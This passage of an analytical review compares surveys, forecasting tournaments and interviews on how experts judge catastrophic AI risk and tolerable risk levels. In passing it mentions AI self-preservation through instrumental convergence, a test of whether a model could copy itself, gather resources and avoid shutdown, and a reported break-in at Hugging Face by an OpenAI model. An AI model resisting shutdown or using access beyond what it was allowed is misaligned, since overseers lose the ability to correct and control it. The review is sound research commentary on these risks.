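The distinction could still matter for deployment. An engineer who is confident they can turn a model off can treat its release as a reversible experiment, while a colleague who doubts this will want stronger evidence before release, even if both have read the same test results.

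Some of the apparent agreement in the survey is shallow. Field reports a consensus that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since 77% agreed. But 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can think that others exaggerate a danger and still want specialists to work on it.

### What the experts had heard of

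Respondents also rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety research. The safety terms included scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) and instrumental convergence (the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal).

In Field's survey, 21% of experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it. The paper's table puts 63% of respondents in the two lowest categories combined, "never heard of it" and "heard of it". The other 37% knew at least a little about the idea, and some of the 63% had heard of it.

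The apparent size of the knowledge gap also depends on the terms chosen. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, compared with 43% for empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, and 41% for Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Many AI experts evidently do not know the vocabulary of other specialisms, including that of safety research.

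Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

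### Whether familiarity causes concern

Field infers that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But the same correlations would appear if people became concerned first and learned the vocabulary afterwards. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers are worried about AI. Half of them read the safety literature, as do 10 of the other 60, and nobody changes their mind as a result. Of the 30 who now know the terms, 20 (67%) are worried, compared with 20 (29%) of the 70 who don't.

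The safety researchers may account for part of the link, since their work attracts worried people and requires them to know the terms. Between 20 and 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and three or four of them agreed that people can always turn AIs off. The seven safety researchers' average score was too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed from 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people the remaining difference could be due to chance.

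Field also ran an experiment that could in principle show which came first. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three texts warned about advanced technology. They were by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy, whose essay deals mainly with other technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

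If sceptics mainly lacked information, the warnings should have had some effect, but only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People also learn much less from a passage that takes under five minutes to read than from months of studying research. Field suggests respondents may have been defensive or found it hard to update their beliefs, which is a different explanation from unfamiliarity.

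Some of the written comments suggest that respondents had thought about the arguments and disagreed with them. One respondent objected that a text extrapolated a trend without allowing that it might level off. Another argued that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Learning the term "instrumental convergence" would not answer either objection.

Field also cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety from a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems, while the philosophical approach considers very advanced ones and is more open to thought experiments. If Steinhardt is right, part of the disagreement comes from epistemic culture, a field's shared habits about what counts as evidence and who counts as an expert. Two researchers could know the same arguments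 and still give them different weight. To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they encounter safety research.

### Leaders of the AI safety community

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

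These figures are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because people rarely become leaders in this field unless they already consider the danger serious. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned that way. One critic objected that they had also favoured people from one circle within the field, which in the critic's estimate represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had then recommended that attendees read memos by prominent members of that circle. Another critic was less concerned about who was invited, and argued that people at a meeting of this size vary too much in influence to all be called leaders of AI safety.

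An organiser replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent. This reply addresses the possibility that the meeting influenced people's answers, but not the objection about who was invited.

Even in this selected group from a single community, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so expectations about timing explained little of the difference.

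Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating, which a single percentage doesn't show. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Respondents who gave high estimates of risk did not always want more work on the best-known danger, takeover by misaligned AI. The average answer leaned slightly towards giving it fewer resources, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. Some may have thought that it already received a large share of the field's attention. In contrast, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

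### Specialists in 24 kinds of risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to loss of control. The team, based at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

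For each risk in their own area of expertise, the experts assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", began at one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. They answered once assuming that organisations and governments would add no further safeguards, and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks that the experts rated most severe.

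| Risk | No further safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Without further safeguards, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These numbers are not comparable with the safety leaders' 25%, because a financial loss of $100 billion is far less severe than human extinction. The 24 percentages also cannot be added, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

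The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe after seeing one another's reasons. Their comments on misaligned AI resemble the two views that Field described. One expert expected AI to be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030, while another argued that any harm would come from human values built into a model, not from goals of its own. If the experts disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, exchanging those arguments should have narrowed the disagreement considerably. But participants shared comments and ratings, not company data, so the exchange could not remove differences in access to confidential test results.

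Saeri and colleagues did not compare the ratings of experts with different employers. Their results by sector concern which industries are most vulnerable to AI, with information, finance and national security at the top. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and only 9 at frontier AI companies. A separate analysis of those nine would reveal little about how people at frontier labs judge risk, especially as each expert rated only some of the risks.

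The way participants were selected probably raised the estimates. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a position in AI safety or governance, or at least three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be unusually concerned, and that experts may be particularly worried about their own specialism. Krewski and colleagues found the opposite among Canadian physicians and toxicologists, who tended to see less risk in hazards close to their own work. The AI specialists may differ because their work consists largely of studying harm.

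All 272 experts also named up to three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by only 27% of the experts. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. As in the UCL survey, people did not always worry most about the harms they would rate as most severe.

The experts agreed more about who should act. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible for addressing them. But one expert compared AI with a knife and argued that holding knife makers responsible for every crime would lead to blunt knives. An engineer who shares that view may leave out deliberate misuse when weighing the harms of a release, while a colleague who holds developers responsible will include it. Saeri and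 colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle.

The study did not ask the experts what level of risk they would tolerate. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, citing dam safety guidelines. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson makes a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation. These comparisons are reasonable, but they do not show whether the 272 experts would want to halt a release.

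### A survey that asked for both numbers

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked separately how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk society should accept. They surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most respondents were not AI engineers, though some were technologists and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government, often in defence, diplomacy or intelligence.

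Twenty-six percent of respondents saw a 10% or higher chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the results, reports that 40% put the chance at 5% or higher.

Respondents were then asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. A further 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. People with similar careers therefore differed widely in the risk they thought society should tolerate.

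Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions.

| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| Lower | 22 | 39% |

The first two rows add up to the survey's best-known result, that 61% of respondents put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. Some of the report's headings wrongly describe all 61% as putting it above that level. Respondents chose from ranges such as 1% to just under 5%, so some of the nine in the middle row may have had an estimate slightly below their limit. With 56 respondents, the 61% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

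The survey does not establish that most of these practitioners want to stop developing AI because, as Fischhoff argues, people accept options, not risks. Suppose an official thinks society should accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe, but estimates the chance at 8% if the United States leads in AI and 12% if a less careful rival does. Both exceed the limit, yet the official would still prefer American leadership unless there were a way to restrain everyone. The survey asked for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, not how much any particular decision would change it.

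Respondents' policy views fit this interpretation. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% wanted to prioritise safety strongly.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or higher. Far fewer gave a catastrophe by 2050 at least a 10% chance, so many must expect failures of control that kill fewer than 10 million people. Asking only about loss of control would have made this group look much more alarmed.

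The sample may lean towards concern about AI. The think tank recruited people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and it acknowledges that the sample probably overrepresents those who see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The institute's support could still have affected which topics the survey covered and who chose to take part, though it does not invalidate the answers.

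### Applying the questions to engineers

Neither Field nor Saeri and colleagues asked AI researchers for a limit on tolerable risk, so their results cannot show whether engineers would answer as the national security practitioners did. The practitioners also judged what society should accept for the sake of national leadership in AI, whereas an engineer advising on a release judges one system with known safeguards, whose release might be delayed by weeks or months.

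Even a survey that asked engineers for both their risk estimates and their limits could mislead if it reported only how many people's estimates exceeded their limits. In the earlier worked example, Engineer B estimated a 2% chance of failure and would accept up to 1%, while Engineer C estimated 0.5% and would accept up to 0.25%. Both estimates are twice the engineer's own limit, but B exceeds the limit because of a high estimate and C because of a low limit.

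Many of the national security practitioners may resemble C. Nearly half of those who named a limit set it below 1%, so even a risk estimate of 2% would have exceeded their limit. To find out whether engineers also resemble C, researchers would have to ask each person for both a risk estimate and a limit, for the same release and the same alternative, and publish the two answers together.

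## Forecasting panels and structured debates

The short readings in Field's survey and the written comments in Saeri and colleagues' study did little to settle experts' disagreements about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested whether much longer debates, including one that lasted four months, do more to resolve them.

### The persuasion tournament

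The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in July 2023. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks. The others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term events such as foreign elections.

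The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made private forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate teams before joining mixed ones. At the end, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning and could revise their numbers at every stage. Teammates voted for the most useful comments, and the institute paid the winners.

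| Event by 2100 | Specialists in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of the world's population | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other natural causes bring about human extinction | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |

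The two groups agreed about asteroids, which have a long historical record. The specialists were therefore not pessimistic about everything, and they could give very small estimates when they had data to support them.

Both groups also expected AI to advance quickly. The AI specialists expected an advanced system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. They disagreed more about what would follow, including which systems people would deploy. The more worried participants thought people would keep using increasingly powerful AI, while the others expected regulation or collective action to keep dangerous systems out of use. An engineer's high risk estimate may therefore reflect little confidence in the people who decide what to release, as well as doubts about the technology.

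Months of argument changed little. At the start, the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Both estimates fell, so the superforecasters moved away from the specialists' initial estimate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news during the tournament might explain the change as well as persuasion could, and he put little weight on its statistical significance.

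Some discussions stalled over what counts as evidence. In one exchange, a specialist relied on risk estimates from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster dismissed them as one person's opinion. Other exchanges were more productive, especially when someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-run questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

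An alternative to this explanation is that people reason soundly from different prior beliefs. The mistake about other people's forecasts could also have a social cause, since someone whose colleagues nearly all worry about AI may assume that most other people do too.

### Looking for a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute next tried to find out which facts would change people's minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to investigate their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, reports that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

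| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

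Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

The groups looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind and would usually be known by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and how they would rate the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how far each person should expect their estimate of that risk to move.

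One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%, and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it did not happen. The expected size of the change is therefore less than 0.02 percentage points. The question was a weak crux for the sceptics because they thought the finding was very unlikely, even though it would increase their estimate tenfold.

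Answering one of the best cruxes would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. All the evidence available by 2030 could have a larger effect, but the researchers measured the questions one at a time and did not know how the answers were related, so they could not calculate the combined effect of several surprising results. People who still disagree after long discussion are also unlikely to find a single question that they expect to settle the matter.

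The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The strongest cruxes for the concerned participants tended to involve research on alignment, though a war between major powers also ranked highly, perhaps because it could speed up investment in AI. Sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. They typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real-world demonstrations could change their minds. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to such a demonstration than another theoretical argument would. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether such incidents change their estimates as they predicted.

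Another strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This could reflect social pressure, but it can also be sensible to take notice when well-informed colleagues change their views.

### Disagreement about the long run

Even the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. The concerned group gave 40%, but put most of that risk before 2100. The groups therefore disagreed largely about when the danger would arrive, although the 1,000-year question also covered more kinds of harm than the one about existential catastrophe. An engineer who expects serious danger in several centuries has less reason to delay a release this year than one who expects it within twenty years.

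Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

This last difference may or may not reflect a general habit of mind. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group needed long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while the sceptics could simply point out that nothing similar had ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether the same people also trust long arguments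 on subjects unrelated to AI.

The study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from profession. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in existential risk. The groups therefore differed in knowledge, training and social circles as well as in the opinions the institute had chosen them for.

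### Conditional forecasts with METR

In August 2025, METR and the institute published a pilot study that split the disagreement into steps. They asked eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and what would happen to society if it did. At that pace, two years would bring as much relative progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match newer models.

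The specialists gave this acceleration a median probability of 20%, compared with 8% for the superforecasters. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, nearly closing the gap with the specialists, whose median was 20.5%. Participants would have learned much less from a result on tasks lasting about a day, since many already expected AI to do well on those.

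The groups did not converge on the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a COVID-scale disaster and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the specialists' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, but the superforecasters' were so low to begin with that they barely changed in absolute terms.

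The participants may have imagined different futures. Specialists generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme results. The samples were tiny, and answers to several questions differed by a factor of thousands or more, so adding or removing one person could change a median considerably. Only one of the eight specialists had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the group does not represent AI experts in general.

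If the pattern holds more widely, engineers at an AI company could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about releasing it. Two of them might accept that a test shows the model can do a researcher's job, and that this will speed up AI development, but expect very different amounts of harm.

### Professions on a standing panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, compares a broader range of professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of 339 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They predicted, among other things, AI's scores on difficult tests, its use at work and its electricity consumption.

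Differences between the professions were small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 passed the usual 5% threshold, when about 20 would have by chance. But individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10%.

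Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in the forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. Since the professions gave similar answers, most of that disagreement must have been between people in the same profession, so an economist's forecast was likely to differ from another economist's about as much as from a computer scientist's.

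This is stronger evidence than a comparison of specialists with superforecasters, because the professions answered the same questions and the institute did not choose them for their opposing views. But the early questions concerned AI's progress and use, not how much risk people would tolerate. Only 20 of the industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel could easily miss a difference between frontier labs and everyone else. Leaders of frontier labs have publicly predicted much faster progress than the panel's typical expert did. They might know more than the panel, have more to gain from optimism, or have chosen their careers because they expected rapid progress.

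The panel's more recent surveys also complicate the idea that superforecasters are simply more sceptical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from 20 April to 11 May that year, both groups gave a median 80% chance that most panel members would agree AGI exists before 2100. AGI meant a system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. If it happened, the typical expert expected it in 2050 and the typical superforecaster in 2047. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

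In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the specialists did. That tournament used different definitions and participants, so the dates do not measure how far anyone moved. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question about AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026 provide more direct evidence. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the experts' average expectation for 2040 rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which narrowed the gap between them by about half. Events may therefore have done more than debate to bring the groups together.

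The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and the public gave 35%.

Experts' estimates of the risk of a much larger catastrophe depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. They saw a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Two engineers could accept both figures and still disagree about the overall risk. Assuming progress is either slow or rapid, an engineer who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%, while one who gives it an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%.

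The panel also disagreed about whether society would react in time. Some members expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill so many people. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a correct prediction because Anthropic had already released the models.

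### Whether early results favour either side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that have now come due. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI achieved in three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the specialists gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%.

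These results favour the specialists' view of AI's abilities, but they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because they all resulted from the same wave of progress. The specialists were too optimistic about green technology. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists may therefore have been right about AI because they expected technologies in general to advance quickly.

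Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was not meaningfully correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. People who disagreed about extinction often made similar predictions about the next few years, because a trend that will soon accelerate can look much like one that won't. Karger had therefore expected the results to be hard to interpret.

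Epoch AI, a research group, found something similar when it analysed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. But three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so this was largely a comparison among worried people. As a group, they predicted most test scores fairly well but were less accurate about AI's effects on society. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much AI would worry the public.

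### Percentages and odds

Comparisons between groups depend on whether people can express small risks as numbers, and the institute found that the public's answers can change enormously with the format. It first asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answers, 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% from AI, fell between those of the specialists and the superforecasters.

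The institute then asked the same people to answer in odds, and showed them the odds of several rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and their median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300.

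The smaller numbers are not necessarily more accurate. When the institute removed the lowest of the example odds, several people chose the lowest one that remained, so they may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Some people with relevant experience may also use percentages loosely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%, which many people would take as a warning.

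At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the two formats on specialists or superforecasters. If both groups reacted the same way, the gap between them would change in size but not direction. If superforecasters were already more used to thinking about very small probabilities, a question in percentages could exaggerate the difference between the two groups' beliefs. Their agreement about asteroids suggests that this doesn't fully explain the gap, although asteroid impacts, unlike AI catastrophes, have a known frequency.

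The problem is more serious when researchers compare a person's risk estimate with the limit that person would accept. An engineer with a limit of 1% might estimate the risk at 2% on one form and 1 in a million on another, which would put the estimate above the limit on the first form and far below it on the second. Researchers would have to ask for the estimate and the limit in the same format, and ideally ask for both again in a second format, before using the answers to decide whether the engineer considers a release too risky.

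### The panel's scenario question

One of the expert panel's best-known results had a different problem. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. But the experts had predicted what percentage of panel members would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. The critic titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

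An expert might see a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert would then predict an average "rapid" vote of about 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), which is 13 percentage points above their own probability. Some respondents may have given their own probability instead of predicting the vote, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question this way.

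The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about votes by arguing that researchers can check the prediction in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought nobody could now be sure what this answer meant.

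Asking about votes can also make groups look more alike than they are. If an economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and an engineer at a frontier lab gives it 60%, and both expect the panel to vote as in the example above, they should predict votes of 27% and 62%. Their answers would then differ by only 35 percentage points, although their views differ by 50. Asking about votes can also make people look less alike, since two people with the same view of AI will give different answers if one has less faith in the panel's judgement.

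Most of the panel's questions did not have this form, so the form cannot explain why the professions gave similar answers overall. But the 2026 question about AGI also depended on what the panel would agree, so its median date of 2050 does not directly measure when the experts themselves expect AGI. titotal recommended asking experts separately for their own probability and for a prediction about the panel. Researchers could then use the first answer to compare professions and the second to check who was accurate.

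## Interviews and studies of AI research communities

Surveys and forecasting panels mostly collect numbers, so they reveal little about which worries a researcher can raise at work without losing colleagues' respect. Which worries are acceptable depends on the field's epistemic culture. Fields may differ, for example, in whether people dismiss an unprecedented danger as speculation or think it careless to ignore. Some researchers have studied these cultures through interviews and observation, and others through published papers.

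### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were about AI systems that can do AI research. If such systems design better successors, which then design better ones, progress could accelerate until it no longer needs people. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and its most extreme form an intelligence explosion.

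Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers worse by speeding everything up. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it. Concentration of power came up in only six, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns.

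Researchers in 16 interviews doubted, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive. At least 11 of them must also have considered automated research a severe risk. The two views are compatible because even a steady acceleration could outpace regulators. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated researchers. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and a lab scientist who expected change to be gradual.

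The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops, one of which was about self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who have published on self-improving AI probably think it matters more than most of their colleagues do. The comparisons between groups also depend on how an AI model classified the transcripts, and Field alone identified the themes.

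### What each group said about the other

Everyone interviewed at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work. One said that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A researcher who had left a lab put more weight on seeing progress firsthand. The researcher said that people inside remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments that progress would soon stop, which "just turned out to be false".

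Academics described a very different atmosphere. A professor said their colleagues take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A doctoral student said anyone who mentions an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher, speaking as an outsider, thought academics also feared losing funding. Academics who don't discuss the idea may therefore disbelieve it, have no interest in it, or be protecting their careers.

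Participants also suggested that selection and incentives explain part of the divide. Lab researchers said that strong believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the labs. Sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

People who have left a lab could help separate these explanations, because they know the lab from the inside but no longer work there. The four in this study had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was. This is consistent with employment having influenced their earlier views, but four people are too few to test this, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

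Lab staff have information that academics lack, because they can use unreleased models and see how much these speed up their work. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics do. It also suggests that companies filter what outsiders learn. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If these accounts are right, an academic who relies on published work might underestimate a danger without being unusually sceptical.

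Outsiders can check a few things for themselves. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), an academic AI researcher and game theorist, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. The system did this from a single prompt, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tested several, with some success. The new model was poor, as expected given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer was surprised by how easy the process was, but the experiment cannot show whether an AI system could build a successor better than itself.

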